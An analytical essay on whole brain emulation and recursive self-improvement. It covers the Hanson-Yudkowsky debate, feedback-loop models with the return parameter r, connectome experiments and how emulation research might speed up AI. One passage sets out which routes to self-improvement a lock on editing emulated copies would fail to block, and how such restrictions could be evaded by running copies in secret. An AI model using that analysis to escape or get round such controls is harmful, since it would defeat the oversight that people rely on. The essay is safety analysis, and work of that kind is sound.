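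One objection is that organisations have long been able to study and improve their own methods, yet none has entered a runaway cycle of self-improvement. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* pointed out that consulting firms specialise in this and have not turned themselves into ever better consulting firms. Another replied that nobody can copy a successful company exactly, because it has nothing like source code, and that the people inside it tend to take the gains for themselves. The same commenter thought a self-improvement loop would be possible if trustworthy software replaced the people. A company of emulations could copy its workers exactly, but copies of ordinary people would presumably still want a share of the gains.

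### Emulation as an unstable stage

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argued that a world with emulations is "not a stable state". If human researchers can design an artificial general intelligence (AGI), simulated humans can design one faster, so such a world would go on to build AGI unless research stopped permanently.

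Salamon named four lasting outcomes: a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, totalitarianism and human extinction. Salamon thought emulation would probably make the better outcomes more likely. Emulations would have human values, so people would know roughly what to expect from them and could prepare safety measures before the technology arrived.

Emulation might also give a careful project more time. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If an emulation project had the same lead and could run its researchers a thousand times faster than humans, it would have four thousand years of thinking time to make AGI safe. Fast emulations might also find it easier to keep track of risky AI experiments, because if they sped up as computers did, the computers would not seem to them to be getting faster.

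The extra time depends heavily on the hardware. The smallest machine that can hold a complete copy was estimated earlier to run at one to three times human speed. At that speed, a four-year lead gives each researcher only 4 to 12 years. The time helps only if the leader spends it on safety, because the same researchers could use it to build a dangerous AI sooner.

Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first, partly because the research it needs also speeds up brain-like AI. Other kinds of AI have since got so far ahead that emulation now looks very unlikely to come first.

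### The 2008 debate about how abrupt it would be

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long online debate about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts with contributions from Shulman and the economist James Miller. Several of the posts are about emulations.

Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The winner would probably be no more than about a year ahead, because there are few very different ways to emulate a brain and a success would attract enormous investment. The winner would then make its emulation cheaper by simplifying the simulation and checking that the simulated person stayed sane. Hanson thought the first few tenfold savings would come easily, but further ones would soon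 be hard to find. The world economy would grow much faster, but information would leak too quickly for one project to take over.

Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. A project with a million emulated engineers could itself be such a community, although its ideas would be less varied if the engineers were copies of a few people.

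Shulman thought that the situation would change abruptly once running an emulated engineer cost less than hiring a human one. From then on, the project's own product would be its best source of researchers. Shulman described this with three quantities: the researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations ($s$), the amount of hardware ($h$), and the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run ($e$). In the short run the hardware is fixed, so

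$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s)$$

The project can run more emulated researchers as its research progresses. A government could also seize the project and give it much of the country's computing power. If 5,000 people had worked on emulation for ten years, a million emulated researchers working at human speed would match those 50,000 researcher-years of work in 18 days.

At the prices estimated earlier, a million copies would cost $80 billion an hour and need 40 billion chips. The cost of a copy would have to fall about 400-fold just to match a senior professional's wage, and human engineers would probably find many of the easy savings before then. Shulman answered that those engineers would still be making substantial progress when emulations became competitive, so there would be more savings left to find.

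Hanson objected that being good at making emulations brings wealth, but not necessarily an advantage in finding cheaper ways to make them, because anyone with money can pay for research. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would get its emulated researchers at cost, while everyone else paid the market price. An economist would not count this as a real saving, because the leader gives up the rent it could have charged for each researcher it keeps. Miller added that a rival could borrow as much as it needed if investors expected it to catch up and make a profit.

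Hanson and Miller seem right if a project's rivals can hire emulated researchers too. But Shulman was considering a project that keeps its method secret, so its rivals could not. Much therefore depends on how far the project could improve before the secret got out.

Yudkowsky did not think that emulations alone would cause an intelligence explosion, because they would just be people running on silicon. But he argued that anyone who knew how to make them a thousand times cheaper without driving them insane would also know how to upgrade them. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed. This is a good reply for the early savings, since engineers can find out by trial and error that some ion channel makes no difference. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for later savings, which would mean replacing whole circuits with simpler programs and therefore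 require knowing what the circuits do.

Miller suggested that the first emulation might run slowly on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, which its builders could rent for about a thousand hours. By the earlier estimates, that would cost $80 million. Someone could therefore demonstrate an emulation long before one was cheap enough to do research, and the world would have years of warning.

### When a research loop accelerates

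Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a simple relation for how fast a system improves:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the skilled effort that goes into improving it (Bostrom's "optimisation power"), and $R$ is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles while recalcitrance triples, improvement slows to two thirds of its earlier rate. The relation helps organise the question, but does not show whether effort or recalcitrance will grow faster.

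Economists use a condition that is easier to test. Suppose emulations do all the research on fixed hardware, and let efficiency be the number of researchers that hardware can run. Let $r$ be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The loop accelerates if $r$ is greater than 1.

This is because each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before. If efficiency has more than doubled in the meantime, the project has more than twice as many researchers and finishes sooner. In Shulman's equation, each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the last. If the first takes a year:

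| $r$ | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Researchers after four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 4 times as many |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 16 times as many |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 64 times as many |

If $r$ is 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years. In reality, some limit would stop the process first.

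Yudkowsky compared the threshold to the one in a nuclear reactor, where the reaction sustains itself if each splitting atom causes at least one more to split on average. In the first reactor, in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. He warned that the comparison is inexact, because engineers have to invent a new software improvement each time.

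More hardware makes the loop faster but does not change $r$. With ten times as many chips, every doubling takes a tenth as long, but a loop with $r = 0.5$ still slows down. Shulman's government project could therefore produce a very large burst of progress without starting a loop that keeps accelerating.

### How far cheaper emulation could go

The equation sets no lower limit on the computation an emulation needs, but there must be one. The detailed event-driven simulation described earlier needs about 320 times as much arithmetic as Carlsmith's central estimate of $10^{15}$ operations per second, so it could be halved about eight times before reaching that estimate. If a faithful copy needed twice as much arithmetic as that simulation, about $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, it could be halved about nine times.

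If the first doubling of research takes a year, halving the cost of the researchers eight times would take about 600 years if $r$ is 0.5, eight years if it is 1, and just under three years if it is 1.5. Even the fastest loop would stop there, after making its researchers about 300 times cheaper.

Eight halvings seem plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or more than nine halvings. But researchers could change anything about those models, whereas an emulation must keep behaving like the original person.

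Most of the cost is memory, so the project would have to shrink the synapse data as much as the arithmetic. But the synapses hold what the person knows, so this part of the loop could end well before eight halvings. Better chips would avoid some of these limits, and a separate AI would not need to preserve anybody's memories.

### Estimates from AI research

Nobody has measured $r$ for emulation, but several economists have estimated it for AI software. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If capability lags, research is held up by the tasks that only humans can do. Efficiency must keep up because a fixed supply of chips has to cover more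 tasks as capability grows.

Emulated researchers would meet the capability condition from the start, at least for mental work, because a good copy of a researcher can do whatever thinking the researcher can. The remaining condition is efficiency, which Tadepalli considers the more likely bottleneck for AI as well. The central estimate of its return, which corresponds to $r$, is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). If the same numbers applied to emulation, eight halvings would take a little over six years at the central value, about 1,900 years at the low end and 18 months at the high end.

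For AI, Tadepalli found a self-sustaining explosion in 49% of simulations, with chips and human researchers held fixed. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, and published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold.

The return has three ingredients:

$$r = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly better technology raises efficiency, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The third parameter, $\lambda$, is how well the work of many researchers adds up, and it is 1 if they never duplicate each other's work. If $r$ is 1.07, lowering $\lambda$ by 7% brings $r$ just below the threshold. Thousands of copies of one researcher would think alike, so they might easily duplicate enough extra work to lower $\lambda$ by that much. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also calls it implausible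 that each doubling of the number of researchers would keep speeding up progress by the same proportion, however many there already were. It still predicts that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

Using a different test, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable models are, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents came out. On this evidence the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger. This is compatible with Tadepalli's result, which is about where the loop would lead if recent trends continued.

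Experiments could also slow the loop. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power needed to run the automated researchers, but not the computing power needed for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Their two models gave conflicting answers. The shortage would probably be worse for emulations, because testing a change to the simulator means running a simulated person, perhaps for months, on chips that could otherwise run a researcher.

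The data behind all these estimates are poor. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, and the post describes the available measures of research effort and results as very imperfect.

Software is also only part of the feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes progress in other technologies and the extra research that a richer economy can fund. In a simple simulation based on AI trends, growth became infinite within six years if AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Several loops that are too weak to accelerate alone might therefore accelerate together. An emulation project could benefit in the same way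 by selling its copies' work and using the money to buy more chips.

### AI companies as a working example

AI companies already run a loop of this kind. A language model's connection strengths stay fixed while it works, so a model that helps write the training code for its successor does not edit itself. The company's staff decide what to try, train the new model and put it to work on the next one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to develop their next models this way.

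It is less clear how much this speeds up progress. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples, with the low-hanging apples standing for easy improvements. Observers cited in the paper think agents can contribute to frontier research without help but have so far made only the easy improvements. If agents do not learn to make harder ones, their contribution will shrink as the easy ones run out.

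AI companies report that using AI has sped up their research. But as Tadepalli points out, each company publishes different statistics, and it is unclear whether these are the most important ones for predicting an intelligence explosion.

AI could do much of the work behind each new model without speeding up progress, if the remaining improvements were also getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they split research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

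Emulated researchers would probably add little to this loop, because AI systems are so much cheaper.

### What withholding write access would block

The effect of a lock depends on whether it applies only to the copies or to the people who run them as well.

| Route to improvement | Blocked if copies cannot edit themselves? | Blocked if nobody may edit copies or their simulator? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy edits its own brain data or simulator code | Yes | Yes |
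| Copies suggest edits to brains, and an operator makes them | No | Yes |
| Copies write a faster simulator, and an operator installs it | No | Yes |
| Copies find better ways to teach other copies | No | No |
| Copies design better chips | No | No |
| Copies earn money that pays for more chips | No | No |
| Copies help to design a separate AI | No | No |

An operator could enforce the narrower lock alone, but it blocks only the first route. Under the wider lock, the operator would also have to give up cheaper and more capable workers, and could not correct mistakes in the copies' learning rules. The last four routes would remain open unless someone controlled what the copies work on, which computers they can use and who sees their results.

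If Hanson is right that the leader would be only about a year ahead, one company's restraint might not matter for long, because a rival without the same rules would soon catch up. Hanson also thought that limits on cheap emulations would create a large black market unless governments everywhere enforced them harshly. Shulman preferred treaties backed by inspections, partly because without them an arms race would leave everyone dependent on the motives of whoever was ahead.

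At first, inspectors could easily find the machines, since 40,000 AI chips are hard to hide. But if the memory and arithmetic required both halved eight times, a copy would fit on about 160 chips, and many companies and criminal groups could run one in secret. The restrictions would get harder to enforce as emulation needed fewer chips. They would also have to stay in place indefinitely, because anyone with a saved brain and a working simulator could start the research whenever enforcement lapsed.

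## AI built from partial knowledge of the brain

The scans, neuron models and learning rules needed for an emulation could first help people build brain-inspired AI, which its makers could redesign as freely as any other program. Rules about editing copies of people can't stop a self-improvement loop that starts this way, before anyone has made a copy. Such an AI might also lack the human values that an accurate copy of a person would have. So far, though, developers have used little neuroscience in AI, and systems that use almost none are far more advanced than those based on the brain.

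### Why partial success could do harm

One critic argues that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the brain emulation problem would leave the world worse off. The critic expects researchers to learn to reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent long before they can reproduce a whole person, and AI companies could use each piece as it came out. The critic would still welcome a true emulation, because a simulated person with ordinary human values might help protect everyone from dangerous AI.

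The argument assumes that some parts of a brain are much easier to reproduce than others. For example, researchers can measure how a neuron responds within milliseconds far more easily than how it changes over days. A project would therefore probably finish the easy parts and get stuck on the hard ones. Engineers might then use machine learning to adjust the unknown parts until the simulated brain performed well. Training it to be useful is easier than training it to resemble a person, so it might behave like a human for 30 seconds and then become less human as its artificial learning rules took effect. Such a system could still be a capable AI despite failing as an emulation.

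The critic doubts that a project could avoid this. A very large team would have to keep its work secret for many years. A team that tried to copy a brain without understanding it would still need to test partial models, and it could copy a piece of cortex well before a whole brain. Leaving out long-term learning would be safer, but the critic thinks the frozen simulation would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have.

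The critic seems right that partial results would come first, but it is less clear that they would be worth much to an AI company. The critic accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscience has achieved. But AI researchers may have found easier ways to make progress.

### Brain recordings as training material

In 2020 a commenter on an online post about uploads suggested a way brain research could help AI even if nobody understood the brain. Language models learn a great deal about the world by predicting text. A network trained to imitate recorded brain activity might likewise learn some of what brains know and how they process it. Incomplete data from many brains could be enough. The resulting AI would not be a copy of anyone, and the commenter expected it years or decades before the first upload, reasoning that people would look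 for a use for such expensive data during the decades between scanning an insect and scanning a human.

The post's author replied that the brain's wiring evolved to suit biological neurons, so it might be little use in a network of artificial ones. If so, better scans would help emulation but not AI much, while better neuron models might help both. But the author conceded that training on brain activity could avoid this problem, because it doesn't require copying the wiring.

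Companies also use such data for other purposes. *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (Dina, 2026) describes Hemispheric, whose 6-billion-parameter model reads brain activity without surgery. The model is meant to examine brains, not to make AI more intelligent.

### Eth's three routes

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three ways to reach human-level AI: building it from scratch, borrowing key features of the brain, and emulating a particular person. Eth agrees with Bostrom that brain-inspired AI is probably the most dangerous. It would be messier than AI built from scratch, so its makers would find it harder to give it the goals they wanted, and unlike an emulation, it would not come with compassion or other human values. Safety plotted against similarity to the brain therefore forms a J-shaped curve, lowest for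 brain-inspired AI and highest for emulation.

Bostrom leaned towards building AI from scratch before developing brain emulation. He argued that people would eventually build such AI anyway because it would be more powerful than emulations, so developing emulation first would add a second dangerous transition. Eth replied that emulated researchers could make the later transition safer.

Eth therefore wanted to speed up emulation without speeding up brain-inspired AI as much. Eth proposed doing this with nanoscale neural probes, devices that would record electrical and chemical signals throughout a living brain. Eth thought emulation almost certainly needed these probes, because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses. Brain-inspired AI might do without them, since its makers could replace any part they didn't understand with an algorithm of their own.

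The probes would also help brain-inspired AI overtake AI built from scratch. Eth thought this mattered less, because emulation and brain-inspired AI need similar knowledge and would probably arrive close together. If emulation were two years behind brain-inspired AI, a three-year boost would put it first. If AI built from scratch were 20 years ahead of both, it would still come first despite the same boost.

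Nobody has built such probes, and AI built from scratch now has a very large lead. It also fits Eth's curve badly, because language models are not tidy, whereas Eth expected such AI to be tidier than a brain. Developers shape the models' behaviour by training and can't simply write goals into them. The models have also learned a lot about human values from human writing, but this doesn't mean that those values are their goals.

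### Byrnes on the brain's learning method

Byrnes doubts that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it. He thinks they could build brain-inspired AI much sooner, because they would only need to know what each circuit achieves. His example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* is the group of about 30 neurons that controls the rhythm of a crustacean's stomach. Researchers have known the wiring for decades and still can't fully explain how these neurons work, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of code.

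Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain that handles most perception and planning. He thinks it uses roughly the same learning method throughout, and that a piece of human cortex does a similar calculation to a piece of rat cortex.

Byrnes is much less confident about the brain stem and hypothalamus, which he thinks contain many separate instincts with no simple logic behind them. These include the social instincts that help make people care about each other. He doesn't think human-level AI needs the social instincts, but he thinks understanding them would help a lot in making it safe. The first brain-inspired AI could therefore learn like a human but lack these instincts.

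In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considers a small team whose AI goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in a very short time. This is easier to imagine if, as he believes, one method in the cortex produces most of human intelligence. An AI with most of that method might do little of interest until its makers added the rest, and then it could learn almost anything. They could then enlarge it by adding hardware. They might not need much, because on Carlsmith's central estimate about 15 AI chips can do as much useful arithmetic as a brain.

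Byrnes argued that nobody has yet found the brain's method, because a complete theory of the cortex could be turned into a program that does science and runs companies, and no such program exists. A commenter objected that people owe their abilities to culture as well as to their brains. The commenter said that even the right method would do nothing impressive without good training and others to imitate, since no brilliant person ever grew up without human contact. A simulation that does little might therefore have the right method but poor training or nobody to imitate.

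Byrnes accepts that someone would have to provide the training, but expects this to be easy. He suggests a virtual world in which the AI can move around and stack blocks, plus free access to the internet, especially YouTube. He also points out that deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language among themselves without having learned an existing one.

The commenter is right that a weak result doesn't prove a method wrong. But culture would be only a small obstacle for a new AI, because so much of it is already online. Learning might still take a while, since a person needs about two decades to grow up and learn a profession. An AI that learned the same way at 20 times human speed would need a year, and its makers would probably need several attempts.

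Language models complicate both positions because they learn a lot from human culture without using the brain's learning method. So that method may not be necessary for human-level AI, even if it would be more efficient.

### What AI has taken from neuroscience

A 2026 estimate of how much emulation research could speed up AI starts by sorting 20 important ideas in AI by how much they owe to the study of brains:

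| Debt to neuroscience | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Strong | Neural networks, convolutional networks |
| Weak | Temporal-difference learning, recurrent networks, experience replay, rectified linear units, attention |
| None | Backpropagation, long short-term memory, dropout, word embeddings, generative adversarial networks, the Adam optimiser, batch normalisation, residual connections, transformers, mixture of experts, scaling laws, diffusion models, learning from human feedback |

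The most recent AI idea that draws heavily on neuroscience is the convolutional network, from 1989, which recognises images partly by applying the same small filters across the whole image. But this requires distant parts of the network to share connection strengths, which real neurons are not known to do. Some ideas went from AI to neuroscience instead. Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning, a way to learn from errors in predicted reward, in 1988, and neuroscientists found a similar signal in dopamine neurons nearly a decade later.

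The original artificial neuron was a poor model of a real one. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls the 1940s theory behind it "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems. This rough idea about brains was still very useful to AI, but most of the progress since then has come from mathematics and engineering.

### Connectomes as designs for AI

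Since 2025 several groups have tested whether a brain's wiring is a good design for an artificial network. They usually compare it with a shuffled version, ideally one in which each neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections.

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological Processing Units*, built a network from the wiring of a fruit fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They kept the connection strengths fixed and trained only the parts that fed in images and read out answers. The network recognised 98% of handwritten digits and 58% of small colour photographs, compared with 97% and 52% for a network with a fixed random middle layer. Ordinary networks have long scored above 95% on the same photographs. A larger system that included the larval network solved 91.7% of chess puzzles, but this is weak evidence about the fly's wiring because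 the system also had a trained network in front and a program that searched ahead through possible moves.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, shows that the connection strengths networks start with can make a comparison of their wiring misleading. A model of the fly's visual system initially learned to detect the direction of movement faster than a randomly wired one, with an error of 0.51 after five training steps compared with 0.70. But both networks had started with connection strengths already trained on the real wiring, and the advantage disappeared when both started from scratch. The test covered only the first ten training steps, so it would have missed any later benefit.

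Other experiments found that the real wiring does help:

- In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), a network with the fly's wiring learned to control a simulated fly faster than shuffled or random networks did.
- *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) reports that the male fly's wiring beat shuffled versions at addition and simple language tasks.
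- In *What Survives on Real Drawings* (2026), shuffling the fly's visual wiring cut a model's accuracy at matching shading patterns in architectural drawings from 86% to 54%. However, an ordinary image network did well without the fly circuit.

An AI company would care much more about the comparison with ordinary networks than the comparison with shuffled wiring. The vision models in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) had fewer parameters than ResNet18, a standard image network, but needed more arithmetic. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) found only a small benefit from using wiring taken from maps of adult human brains. A simple artificial pattern of mostly local links with a few random long ones did at least as well as the human wiring.

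None of these experiments improved a leading AI system. They are weaker evidence about what brain research could do later, because the detailed maps are of flies and the human maps are very coarse. A wiring map also leaves out the learning rules, which Byrnes considers the important part.

The data do spread quickly, as the critic of emulation research would expect. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that developers have got the male fly's connectome to play computer games and have tried to make it park a car and trade Bitcoin.

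### About a day per $100 million

The 2026 estimate concludes that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. It assumes that neuroscience relevant to computation speeds up AI progress by 3%, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends on it in a year:

$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \approx 0.8 \text{ days}$$

The low and high cases are 0.2 and 4 days. The 3% is an average over very different possibilities, and the most likely value was judged to be zero.

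The estimate also covers the possibility of a sudden breakthrough. If neuroscience had a 20% chance per decade of finding something that saved AI researchers five years, it would speed up AI by 10% on average. The $100 million would then bring advanced AI forward by about 2.6 days on average. That average reflects a chance of about 1 in 700 of bringing it forward by five years, which is more worrying than a certain delay or gain of a few days.

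The calculation assumes emulation research is no more useful to AI than other neuroscience of this kind. The critic would reject this assumption, because emulation research aims directly at what makes brains work. If it were ten times as useful per dollar, the central estimate would be eight days. The estimate also grows with the budget. On the original assumptions, a $30 billion programme to emulate a human would bring advanced AI forward by nearly eight months, if it finished before other research produced such AI.

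Some of the money now goes directly into studying brains to build better AI. Flourish, a company founded in 2025, has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*. It plans to study real neurons with electron microscopes to design AI that uses far less energy, and reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. It doesn't need to copy anyone's brain, so it could succeed without solving most of the problems that make emulation hard.

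### Now that other AI is ahead

The rise of language models weakens the argument that emulation research is dangerous. If AI built with little knowledge of the brain reaches human level within a few years, later discoveries about the brain can't have caused it. AI is also helping neuroscience, for example by tracing neurons in brain scans, more than neuroscience is helping AI.

Brain research could still matter if current methods stall, or if it supplies something they lack. People keep learning throughout their lives, and their brains use very little energy. If researchers found out how the brain does either, AI companies could immediately try the method with their existing chips and training data. A discovery that would once have led to a small experimental system could now improve AI that is already very capable.
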